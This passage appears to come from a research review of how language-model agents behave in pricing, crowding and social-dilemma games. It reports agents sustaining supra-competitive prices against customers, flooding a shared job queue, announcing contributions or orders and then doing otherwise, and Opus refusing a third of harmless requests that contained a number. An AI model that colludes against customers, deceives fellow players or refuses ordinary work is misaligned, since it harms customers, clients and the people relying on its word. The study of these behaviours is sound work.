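| **DeepSeek** | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| **GPT** | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |

The rules, prompt and information were the same in every row, so the differences come from the models. These differences are too large for the payoffs alone to have determined the price.

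### When a low index means a high price

GPT's index is negative even though its sellers charged more on average than a monopolist would. If all four sellers charge 3.00, about 93% of customers buy nothing and each seller earns only 0.034. The index is then (0.034 − 0.082)/(0.201 − 0.082), or about −0.40. The index is also negative if all four charge 1.20, which is below the competitive level, so one needs the price to tell whether a negative index reflects fierce competition. Prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of GPT's 20 runs and fell below cost in two.

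Some Gemini markets also got stuck at 3.00, the price at which Gemini always opens. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although a seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 14 times as much that round. The threat of returning to competitive pricing could not have deterred such a cut, because every seller would have earned more at the competitive price than at 3.00.

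### Why markets with GPT rarely settle

The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculations. The agents mostly planned to stay close to the other sellers' prices and adjust if the gap grew too large. Agents that only follow one another have no reason to stop at any particular price, so the last move determines where the market price goes. They resemble the two sellers that copied each other's last price, a case that Milgrom and Roberts's result on adaptive learning does not cover.

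Two GPT sellers were usually enough to keep the other sellers from settling. Markets with only Gemini sellers settled in 19 of 20 runs, but markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers settled in only one. Lee suggests that the other models responded to GPT's small moves as if they were signals, which made GPT move again. Across all combinations of models, 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

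Having different models in a market did not by itself prevent prices from settling. In markets without GPT, prices settled in 50 of 60 runs with two models and 52 of 60 with one.

### What mixing did to prices and profits

The table below compares each mixed market with the average of its models' own markets.

| Models | Index | Average of own markets | Price | Average of own markets | Settled runs |
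|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini, Claude** | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 20 |
| **Gemini, DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 14 |
| **Claude, DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 | 16 |
| **Gemini, GPT** | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 1 |
| **Claude, GPT** | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek, GPT** | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 | 2 |
| **All four** | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 5 |

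Lee concludes from the index that Gemini makes a mixed market more collusive and that Claude makes it less collusive when Gemini is absent. The evidence for any single mixture is weak. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time, and none of the seven effects is significant in Lee's main test after correction for this. The drop in the four-model market remains significant after correction in a second test, but only barely. The effect of mixing Gemini with GPT also changed direction between the two days of data collection. Across all mixed markets, the index averaged 0.31, which is not significantly different from the 0.40 for single-model markets.

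The prices suggest a different explanation for Gemini's effect. Gemini and Claude together charged almost exactly the average of what they charged separately. Their profits rose because Gemini alone tends to price above the monopoly level and Claude alone tends to price below it, while together they priced close to it. Customers were only slightly worse off than the average across the two single-model markets. In all seven mixtures, the price was below the average of the models' own markets, though Lee's tests cover only the index. In the four-model market, the price was lower than in any single-model market.

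Lee attributes final prices to how the models behave in the first 30 rounds. Gemini and Claude opened high, followed their rivals down, and then rarely changed their prices. After round 30, Gemini changed its price in 8% of rounds and Claude in 3%, so the price reached by then usually lasted. The opening price alone does not reliably predict the final price. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, but prices in its own markets ended lower. Early on, DeepSeek changed its price in 77% of rounds and responded to 63% of new undercuts by cutting its own price.

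### Why the price leader earns less

In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Gemini, whose presence kept prices high, earned the least of the three models that usually settle.

When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek seller sells 27% more units than a Gemini seller at a 7% smaller margin, so it earns 18% more. Economists call it price leadership when one seller holds the price up and the others take some of its customers by charging slightly less.

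The gap lasted because Gemini seldom reacted. After round 30, it cut its price following only 22% of new undercuts. A Gemini seller that lowered its price to 1.79 would have earned about 12% more if the others had not changed theirs. Unless such a cut would have set off further cuts, Gemini's position as leader came from the model's own tendencies and lowered its profit.

The ranking varied. Gemini and Claude earned the same amount in 14 of their 20 runs together, and Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in the four-model market.

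Leaders and followers can also emerge when all the sellers run the same model. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts, one of which mentioned that undercutting increases sales. Both agents charged more than the competitive price, but the one whose prompt didn't mention undercutting charged more and earned less. Bichler and colleagues connected two copies of Gemini 3 Flash to a market in different ways. By the last 100 rounds, one copy always charged the highest price allowed. The other matched that price two-thirds of the time, charged slightly less otherwise, and took 66% of the profit. With another combination of connections, the lower-priced agent took 86%. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these markets only once.

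### Differences in aims, information and learning method

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several differences between the agents one at a time. They mostly used two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' original market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The agents ran an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek's R1. The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones 0. Each pairing was run ten times, and each run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

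| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | 1.80 | 22% | 195 rounds |
| **Both impatient** | 1.47 | 0% | 159 rounds |
| **One patient, one impatient** | 1.62 | 10% | 141 rounds |
| **One without its rival's past prices** | 1.58 | 7% | 151 rounds |
| **32 billion and 14 billion parameters** | 1.78 | 21% | 458 rounds |
| **Language model and fixed Q-learner** | 1.51* | 2% | 1,000 rounds |
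| **Language model and learning Q-learner** | 1.58* | 8% | 1,000 rounds |

*The lower of the two prices in the last round, because these pairs never met the 5% test.

Unequal patience and unequal information both reduced prices, as the theory of repeated games predicts. In the earlier example, two sellers earn 36 each at a price of 6 and 32 each at the competitive price of 4. A seller that drops to 4 while the other stays at 6 earns 40 for one round. Suppose the rival notices the cut with probability ρ and then charges 4 forever. Keeping the price at 6 is worthwhile if the seller's discount factor δ satisfies

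δ ≥ (40 − 36) / [(40 − 36) + ρ(36 − 32)] = 1/(1 + ρ)

The threshold is 0.5 if the rival notices every price cut and 0.67 if it notices half of them. A seller has more reason to undercut when its rival sees less, so the better-informed seller has the stronger incentive. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the better-informed seller charged 1.55 and its rival charged 1.60.

The theory predicts the direction of this effect better than its size. With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller in the example should keep its price at 6 even if its rival notices only about 5% of cuts. An agent that can't see its rival's prices can still see its own sales fall, so it has some chance of noticing a cut.

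When the sellers differed in patience, prices stayed higher than the theory of threats would suggest. No future punishment can deter a seller with a discount factor of 0, so threats cannot keep the price above the competitive level. A patient seller can still gain by charging more if its rival's best response is to raise its own price by a smaller amount, as in the earlier example without threats. In this market, the patient seller would do best to charge about 1.63, and the impatient seller's best response would be about 1.54. These prices average 8% above the competitive price, close to the 10% that Keppo and colleagues observed. The payoffs may therefore explain most of the remaining increase, although the agents did not know the demand formula and may have reached similar prices for other reasons.

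In a check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the conclusion can depend heavily on whether one measures prices or profits. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% more for a pair with unequal patience and 42% more for a pair with unequal information. Keppo and colleagues take these lower prices as support for their main results. But the monopoly price is only 31% above the competitive price, so all three pairs charged more than the monopoly price. If both sellers charge the average price for their pair, the profit-based collusion index is about 0.14 for the two patient agents and 0.97 for the pair with unequal patience. By this estimate, unequal patience lowered the price but raised profits close to the monopoly level.

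The impatient GPT-5-mini agents did not maximise even their immediate profit. Two of them charged 1.05 on average, barely above cost, when either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its own price to about 1.33 while the other's stayed the same. The instruction to care only about the present may have made them undercut each other rather than look for a best response.

### Three, four and five sellers

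Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers, all running the 32-billion-parameter model. They measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but that price falls as more sellers enter. The last column below uses the competitive price for each number of sellers:

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
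| **2** | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| **3** | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| **4** | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| **5** | 1.51* | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

*The lowest price in the last round, because these groups never met the 5% test.

Three sellers reached 2.00, the monopoly price for a market of that size. Measured against the right benchmark, four sellers raised prices by about the same percentage as two. Two sellers took 195 rounds to meet the 5% test, four took 542, and five never met it. Adding sellers therefore made coordination slower and eventually weaker, but prices didn't fall to the competitive level within 1,000 rounds.

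### Which differences matter

The two studies seem to disagree about whether differences between sellers protect customers, but the effect of each difference on the agents' incentives explains much of the disagreement. An impatient seller gains less from keeping the price high, and a seller whose rival can't see its price risks less by cutting it, so both differences change which prices can last.

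Using a different model with the same aims and information does not change those incentives. Often it affects only where prices start, how long they take to settle, and which seller follows the other. This fits Keppo and colleagues' pairing of a larger and a smaller model, which took more than twice as long to settle but reached nearly the same price. They call the larger model the leader because it kept its price steady early on, but in the run they describe, it later moved to 1.75 and undercut the smaller model, which stayed near 1.80. The two models come from the same family and may behave alike in many ways, whereas Lee's came from four developers. In a game where sellers choose quantities, *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise found that pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

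The choice of model still matters a great deal, as Lee's single-model markets show. Patient sellers can sustain many prices, and the models' tendencies help determine which price a market reaches. Sellers that all run the same cautious model may therefore charge less than sellers in a mixed market that includes a bolder one.

This explanation doesn't fit the Q-learners well, because they had the same discount factor as the language model and the pairs still never settled. Keppo and colleagues argue that a Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. Unfamiliarity may be just as important, because each Q-learner had trained only against another Q-learner. The trained programs in Calvano and colleagues' study needed tens of thousands of rounds to return to high prices with a new partner, far more than the 1,000 rounds here. The Q-learner also remembered only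 the previous round, while the language model saw up to 100, so the two differed in information as well as learning method.

GPT in Lee's markets is another exception. It had the same aims and information as its rivals but still kept most markets from settling. In both cases, the problem was how one agent reacted to the other's moves.

Pairing different learning methods can raise or lower prices. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that pairing two different methods made collusion less likely. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step otherwise. The language model matched the program's price from round 3, so both kept selling and the program kept raising its price. By round 21, both had reached the highest price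 allowed. Another opponent, which could work out what every possible price would have earned, stayed just below the language model's price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

### How far the results reach

Lee used each developer's cheapest model with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Shops that reprice thousands of products may well choose such models, but stronger models could behave differently. For instance, a model that calculates its profits might not drift as GPT-5 Nano did.

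More reasoning does not reliably lower prices. Fish and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agents kept prices high even at a high reasoning setting. Bichler and colleagues ran a pair of differently connected GPT-5.6 Terra agents once with reasoning and once without, and the agents kept prices near the ceiling both times. They split the profit equally without reasoning, but one agent took 96% of it when they used reasoning. Reasoning may therefore affect who collects the profit more than what customers pay.

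The markets were also simple, with equal and constant costs, no new sellers, and a fixed demand formula. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents still charged high prices when demand fluctuated or one seller had a better product, but both sellers in those tests ran the same model. Nobody has shown how a mixed group would respond to such changes. A market whose price stays wherever it is after 30 rounds might behave quite differently if a change in costs or a new competitor made sellers start searching for a price again.

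## When choosing alike wastes a limited resource

Sellers that all charge the same high price gain at their customers' expense, but agents in a crowding game lose by choosing alike because they overload one option while another stands idle. They would earn more by spreading out, yet they often crowd together even when they pursue higher payoffs.

### A forecast that defeats itself

The standard example is set in El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagines 100 people who each decide once a week whether to go there. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many came in past weeks. If they all use the same forecast, it will be wrong, because all 100 go when it predicts a quiet night, and the bar is empty when it predicts a crowd.

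Arthur then simulated people with different forecasts. He wrote several dozen simple rules and gave each person a random handful. Each person followed whichever of their own rules was currently the most accurate. If 35 people came last week, for example, one rule predicts 35 again, so a person relying on it goes. Another predicts 65, the mirror image around 50, so a person relying on it stays at home. Average attendance always settled at 60, although people kept changing rules and attendance kept moving around the average.

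This works because people drop rules that fail and the rules differ enough for some people to go while others stay home. Arthur points out that if every rule could only predict attendance below 60, all 100 people would come every week. In his later summary, *The El Farol Bar Problem*, he also says the result depends on a reasonable diversity of forecasts.

The two-server game is the smallest version of the problem. If both agents independently choose server A with the same probability p, they end up on different servers with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is zero when both follow the same fixed rule, and it reaches its maximum of one half when each tosses a fair coin. If one agent always chooses A and the other always chooses B, they succeed every time. Agents therefore need either a difference between them or a reliable source of chance, and a difference works better. Language models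 often made the same choice when they were rewarded for differing, which shows that they are weak at both.

### One recovered server

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested a larger version of this problem on groups of 16 language-model agents. Each agent had one job to complete within four rounds. In each round, it could send the job to server A or server B, or wait. B could process two jobs per round. A was out of order for the first two rounds, then could process six per round. When a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones it accepted, and the other agents could try again. All the agents read the same status report, which was two rounds out of date, so in the last two rounds it still listed A as unavailable.

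The agents first had to discover that A was working again. In one version of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 61% of deadlines when given only the basic rules. Adding 69 words about how A might recover cut this to 7%. Adding a reminder of the existing rules, of about the same length, cut it only to 52%.

They then had to spread out. To study this step alone, the researchers scripted the first three rounds so that nine jobs remained with one round to go. Every agent saw the same record of a job that A had just processed. If m agents choose A and b choose B, together they complete

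min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. Nine requests to A complete six jobs and leave B idle, while seven to A and two to B complete eight. Crowding onto A is not an equilibrium. An agent that chooses A along with the other eight succeeds with probability 6/9, and it would be certain to succeed at B. If all nine choose A independently with the same probability, the best probability is 74%, which completes 7.40 jobs on average.

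None of the five models tested reached that level. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every request to A and completed about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending 68% of its requests to the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs.

The agents did not know that nine jobs were left, so they could not have worked out the best split. But the missing number does not seem to be the main obstacle. When the researchers told them the number, Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another.

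Seeing what others did can even make agents switch servers together. In a version where server A never failed, Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose A. The ten that A rejected then all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. Without this information, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

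Choosing alike does no harm when there is enough capacity. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one extra round, A could finish everything by itself, so Luna and Haiku lost nothing by crowding onto it.

### Different numbers for different agents

Ezaki and colleagues also added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In one arrangement, all nine agents in a group saw the same number. In another, each saw a different one. Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often, so the full set of prompts was identical and only the grouping changed. The average numbers of completed jobs were:

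| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent about 74% of its requests to A whether its agents had the same number or different ones, so testing the agents one at a time would have shown no difference between the two arrangements. The groups did differ, because Sol used the number to choose a server. In a related test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and it chose B two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. Agents with the same number therefore tended to choose the same server, and some groups sent most of their requests to B.

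Haiku ignored the numbers. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number, so its results are weak evidence of how it would have divided the work. An explicit rule also had mixed effects. The researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and left the rest free to choose. Haiku's groups improved from 6.00 jobs to 7.33, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many agents that were free to choose also used B.

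Many prompts already contain numbers not meant as a source of randomness, such as record identifiers. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to participate in a task. The group did best when the share that participated was close to one third. Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the identifier as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

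When each agent had a different random identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choices. When all four agents saw the same identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's chose unanimously, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The result was worse than if nobody had participated. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently helped, but 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

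Different identifiers did not help when the system created them at the same moment in a common format that begins with the time. The identifiers then started with the same digits, which represented a low number, so more than nine in ten agents participated. Agents with different inputs can therefore still act alike if the inputs match in the part the model uses.

### A warning that keeps a jam in place

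One way to prevent crowding might be to remind agents that others are reading the same information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 agents that chose between two roads every day. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on that road, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone. The agents, based on GPT-5.4 mini, remembered their own last five journeys and received one of four daily messages:

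| Daily message | Median of average journey times |
|---|---|
| **None** | 96 minutes |
| **Yesterday's journey time on each road** | 71 minutes |
| **A tip naming the emptier road** | 64 minutes |
| **The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it** | 95 minutes |

With no message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the jam moved with them. With the tip alone, about half followed it, so agents built on the same model split almost evenly between the roads. The warning made almost all of them avoid the emptier road because they expected others to rush there. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a journey on the busy road took 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have needed only 26, so the split was not an equilibrium, but it was still in place after 100 rounds.

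The agents' response to the warning prevented the rush it predicted, just as people's response to a shared forecast makes the forecast wrong in Arthur's El Farol bar problem. The people in Arthur's model would soon have dropped a rule that failed every week, but these agents received the same warning each day and kept acting on it.

The severity depends on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more often, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively, to their average journeys. Turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.4 mini's journeys under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even with the tip alone.

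The format of a message can affect whether agents synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents move around a circle after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. Claude agents did the reverse in one of the settings.

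Giving agents different information shortened road journeys. In groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents, journeys averaged 71 minutes when everyone saw yesterday's times and 95 minutes when everyone saw the tip and warning. When 5 agents got the warning and 15 got the times, the average fell to 65 minutes. The agents that saw the times crowded onto the emptier road, and the warned agents offset this by staying off it.

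Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw the times or the warning. Some people habitually followed the tip and others avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced, although the experiment did not isolate this cause. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and they averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. If those agents had been travelling for clients, the clients would have had shorter trips by choosing for themselves.

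### When better models become the crowd

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied whether a better model would find the less crowded option. They used the minority game, a descendant of the El Farol problem, in which an odd number of agents choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win.

Suppose ordinary agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε. Better agents notice the lean and choose the other side with probability q. On average, each ordinary agent adds 2ε to the lean and each better agent takes away 2q − 1. If better agents make up a share f of the population, the two effects cancel when

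f = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε at 0.1 and q at 0.8, this share is 25%. The better agents usually win while their share is below that level. If their share rises above it and they all keep using the same rule, the side they favor becomes the crowded one and they do worse than the ordinary agents. They would keep an advantage if they could divide themselves between the sides, but it would shrink as their share grew.

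Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with 11 agents, some on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and noisy advantage. Groups of two or three Pro agents had none, and groups of six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. A shared rule that ignored the other agents produced the same reversal, so the cause may be that the Pro agents made similar choices, whether or not they were good at predicting what the others would do. Giving the agents private random numbers did not restore the advantage, because they seldom acted on them.

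### Scarcity and the right coin

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) compared increasingly sophisticated populations of AI agents. Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. They ran on small, older language models with at most 410 million parameters. Each model read how many agents had requested access in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Code outside the model turned this prediction into a probability that demand would fit within capacity, which the agent used to decide whether to request access. In some populations, agents also learned how far to follow or oppose their model's prediction.

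Populations with diverse models and learning overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software, but invest in diverse models and learning if it has five stations.

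The simplest population had an advantage that the others lacked. Its agents tossed a weighted coin, and Johnson set the probability of a request to the capacity divided by seven, so that average demand equalled capacity. The other agents had no such setting and had to reach a suitable request rate through predictions or learning. To see how much this matters, compare Johnson's weighted coins with seven fair coins, which involve no diversity, learning or knowledge of the capacity. The chance of an overload in each round is:

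| Capacity | Weighted coins | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 26% | 94% |
| **2** | 32% | 77% |
| **3** | 35% | 50% |
| **4** | 36% | 23% |
| **5** | 36% | 6% |
| **6** | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins do worse than the weighted coins when the capacity is three or less and better when it is four or more, the same crossover Johnson found. With a capacity of one, his most sophisticated population caused an overload in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coins. Much of the pattern may therefore come from knowing the capacity rather than from the agents' simplicity. Capacity can also be wasted when overloads are rare. With a capacity of six, fair coins almost never cause an overload, but they leave 2.5 places empty on average.

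Comparisons among the more sophisticated populations are fairer. At a capacity of two, letting the learning agents sense others and form groups with similar agents reduced overload by 12 percentage points. When the resource was very scarce, learning agents with identical models caused more overloads than those with diverse models.

The payoffs also give agents a reason to abandon the weighted coins. An agent wins if it requests access and demand stays within capacity, or if it holds back and there is an overload. With seven weighted coins and a capacity of two, requesting access wins 45% of the time and holding back wins 23%. An agent that responds to its payoffs will therefore request access more often, and if all the agents do so, overloads will become more frequent.

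Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game in which the agents did know the capacity and the size of the group. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models caused overloads in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for agents that decide by flipping coins weighted in Johnson's way. In the equilibrium where all four agents use the same mixed strategy, each requests access 65% of the time, and the resource is overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models caused overloads about as often as this equilibrium predicts, and only the larger ones caused clearly more.

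Model size may not explain that gap, because the personalities in the prompts and the methods of adding randomness also varied. With three agents and a capacity of one, agents prompted to be cautious caused overloads in 25% of rounds, and those prompted to be optimistic caused them in 89%.

### Advice from a few models

Agents that choose alike can waste information as well as capacity. In the hiring example of Ballestero and colleagues, the share of productive recruits fell from 73% to 69% when both firms read the same document instead of different ones. If both read the CV, a productive applicant whose CV happens to be weak is rejected by both, but if one firm reads a letter instead, a good letter can still persuade it. Firms that read different documents also compete for fewer of the same people, so each can set a higher standard and still fill its posts.

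Many people may soon make such choices with advice from the same few AI models. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In its model, each AI provider advises a fixed share of the people in each role, such as buyers or sellers, and tries to maximise its clients' total payoff. The clients always follow the advice.

In a single round, shared advice creates new equilibria only if some provider advises people in more than one role of the same interaction. A provider that advises only buyers faces the same incentives as an independent buyer. One that advises both sides also considers how its clients affect one another. For example, in the two-server game, it could send one client to A and the other to B. But a model that answers each client separately, in the same way, would send both to the same server. A shared adviser can therefore prevent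 or cause crowding, depending on whether it plans for its clients together and can tell them apart.

Advising more people does not always help a provider's clients. Shaki and colleagues describe a game in which ten players each pick a number from 1 to 100. All players whose number was picked by exactly four people share a prize of 100. One provider advises five players, another advises four, and a third advises only one. The provider with four clients can give them all the same number, and they average 12.25. The provider with five has to give one client a different number from the other four, so its clients average just under 10. The smallest provider's single client gets nothing. In a game that rewards being in the majority, clients of the larger provider do better.

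If the providers interact repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. This holds even though none of them sees which model advised a particular person. The providers take turns changing their advice at random moments. If behaviour then shifts by more than the provider whose turn it is could have caused, another provider must have broken the agreement. These theoretical results assume that people follow the advice and never switch providers, and that providers plan for all their clients together, whereas today's models are mostly designed to be useful to one user at a time.

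### A flooded job queue

Anthropic found a more extreme case of waste when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic gives this as an example of how agents built on the same model tend to make the same decision. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment gave their separate versions of the code the same name. But similarity may not be the main cause of the flooded queue. An agent that asked less often would probably have lost its place to the rest, so agents from different developers would have had the same reason to keep asking. On the two roads, by contrast, an agent could have helped itself and the others by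 switching.

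## When every agent's best choice harms the group

An agent that held back from the flooded job queue would only have lost its place to the others, as in a social dilemma. The payoffs in such games should make different agents behave most alike, because each agent can find its best response without guessing what the others will choose.

### Four agents and a common pot

Suppose four agents hold 10 units each and can put any number of them into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the agents share it equally. A contributed unit becomes 1.6 units, of which the giver gets back 0.4. An agent that gives all or nothing faces these payoffs:

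| Others who give everything | Payoff if it keeps its 10 | Payoff if it gives its 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 4 |
| **1** | 14 | 8 |
| **2** | 18 | 12 |
| **3** | 22 | 16 |

Keeping everything earns an agent 6 more than giving everything in every row, so it is the dominant choice. If all four agents keep their units, each earns 10, whereas each would earn 16 if they all gave. Where users copy higher-earning strategies, keeping spreads. A reward of more than 0.6 per contributed unit would make giving earn more than keeping and reverse the spread.

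### Choices that grow alike as giving declines

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues ran a three-agent version in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025). Each group consisted of copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large, all from 2024. The agents knew the game would last ten rounds, and in each round each agent either contributed 10 units or kept them. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so a contributor got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of its 10 units.

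About half of the agents contributed at first. As that share fell, the three agents' choices became more alike, and by the tenth round Mistral's agents almost always made the same choice as each other. Agents prompted to be selfish matched within a few rounds, while those prompted to be cooperative kept making different choices for much longer.

The agents can grow more similar without imitating one another. If three agents each contribute with probability 50%, independently of one another, all three make the same choice 25% of the time. At 10% they match 73% of the time, and at 2% they match 94% of the time. Anything that pushes contributions towards zero will therefore make the agents look alike.

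The payoffs were only part of the cause. Agents contributed more when the multiplier was higher, even though keeping was the better choice in a single round at all three levels. Contributions also fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. The averages come from six to ten games per condition, so small differences between the models mean little.

Newer models don't all follow this downward path. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, the agents planned privately, announced an action in turn, and then chose freely. In the public-goods game, each agent had 5 tokens, and a contributed token returned 0.3 to its giver. The average payoffs imply these contributions in groups of a single model:

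| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 5% | 1% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 40% | 8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0% | 43% |

In the first round, Claude's agents all announced a contribution but kept everything. After that, they mostly did what they announced, and their contributions grew. The prompts didn't specify when the game would end, so an agent could gain by giving if that led others to give later. Under the same payoffs, two other models moved towards the one-round equilibrium, while Claude moved away from it.

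### Who gains in a mixed group

Shi and colleagues also mixed the models, and the differences were largest in a game in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 in enjoyment and only 1.2 to the diner's own share of the bill, so ordering it is the dominant choice. But each diner earns only 2 if everyone orders it, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

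In groups of one model, GPT and Claude practically always ordered the expensive dish, and Llama the cheap one. Everyone at a table pays the same share, so the payoffs reveal how often each model ordered the expensive dish in mixed groups. These are the results when the lone agent announced first:

| Group | Lone agent earns | Others earn | Lone agent orders expensive | Others order expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
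| **Llama with four GPTs** | 0.82 | 2.37 | 69% | 100% |
| **Llama with four Claudes** | 0.02 | 2.62 | 48% | 100% |
| **GPT with four Llamas** | 4.15 | 2.60 | 34% | 3% |
| **Claude with four Llamas** | 5.99 | 1.95 | 89% | 8% |

A lone Llama lost because it ordered the expensive dish less often than its companions did, though far more often than it did among its own copies. The others gained because every cheap order lowered their bill. GPT and Claude earned exactly 2 each when grouped together, so mixing models created winners and losers only when one of the models cooperated.

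According to Shi and colleagues, Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. This fits the finding that the lone Llama's payoff fell to 0.23 among GPTs and −0.10 among Claudes when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. But two Llamas among three GPTs earned 4.38 each, while the GPTs earned only 1.53. The payoffs imply that the GPTs ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, though they had never done so among themselves. Which model exploits which can therefore depend on the make-up of the group, so testing one mix of models is a poor guide to how another will behave.

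In the public-goods game, the gaps between models never exceeded 0.45. One reason is that giving a token changes payoffs less than ordering a cheap meal does. The giver loses 0.7 and each other player gains 0.3, whereas the diner loses 3.8 and each companion gains 1.2. An agent can also give one token at a time, which limits how far others can exploit it.

### Sharing a lake

Piatti and colleagues made shared resources a standard test for language models in 2024 with GovSim, a simulation in which agents live off a shared resource and must keep it from running out. Shi and colleagues test newer models with a simpler fishing game. Five agents can each catch up to 5 fish per round. If they catch more than 15 in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything that round, but the next round starts with a full lake.

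Five agents that catch 3 fish each are in equilibrium, because one more fish would leave everyone with nothing. They are also in equilibrium if they catch 5 fish each, because no single agent can save the lake by catching less. Since both outcomes are equilibria, a collapse here is partly a failure to coordinate.

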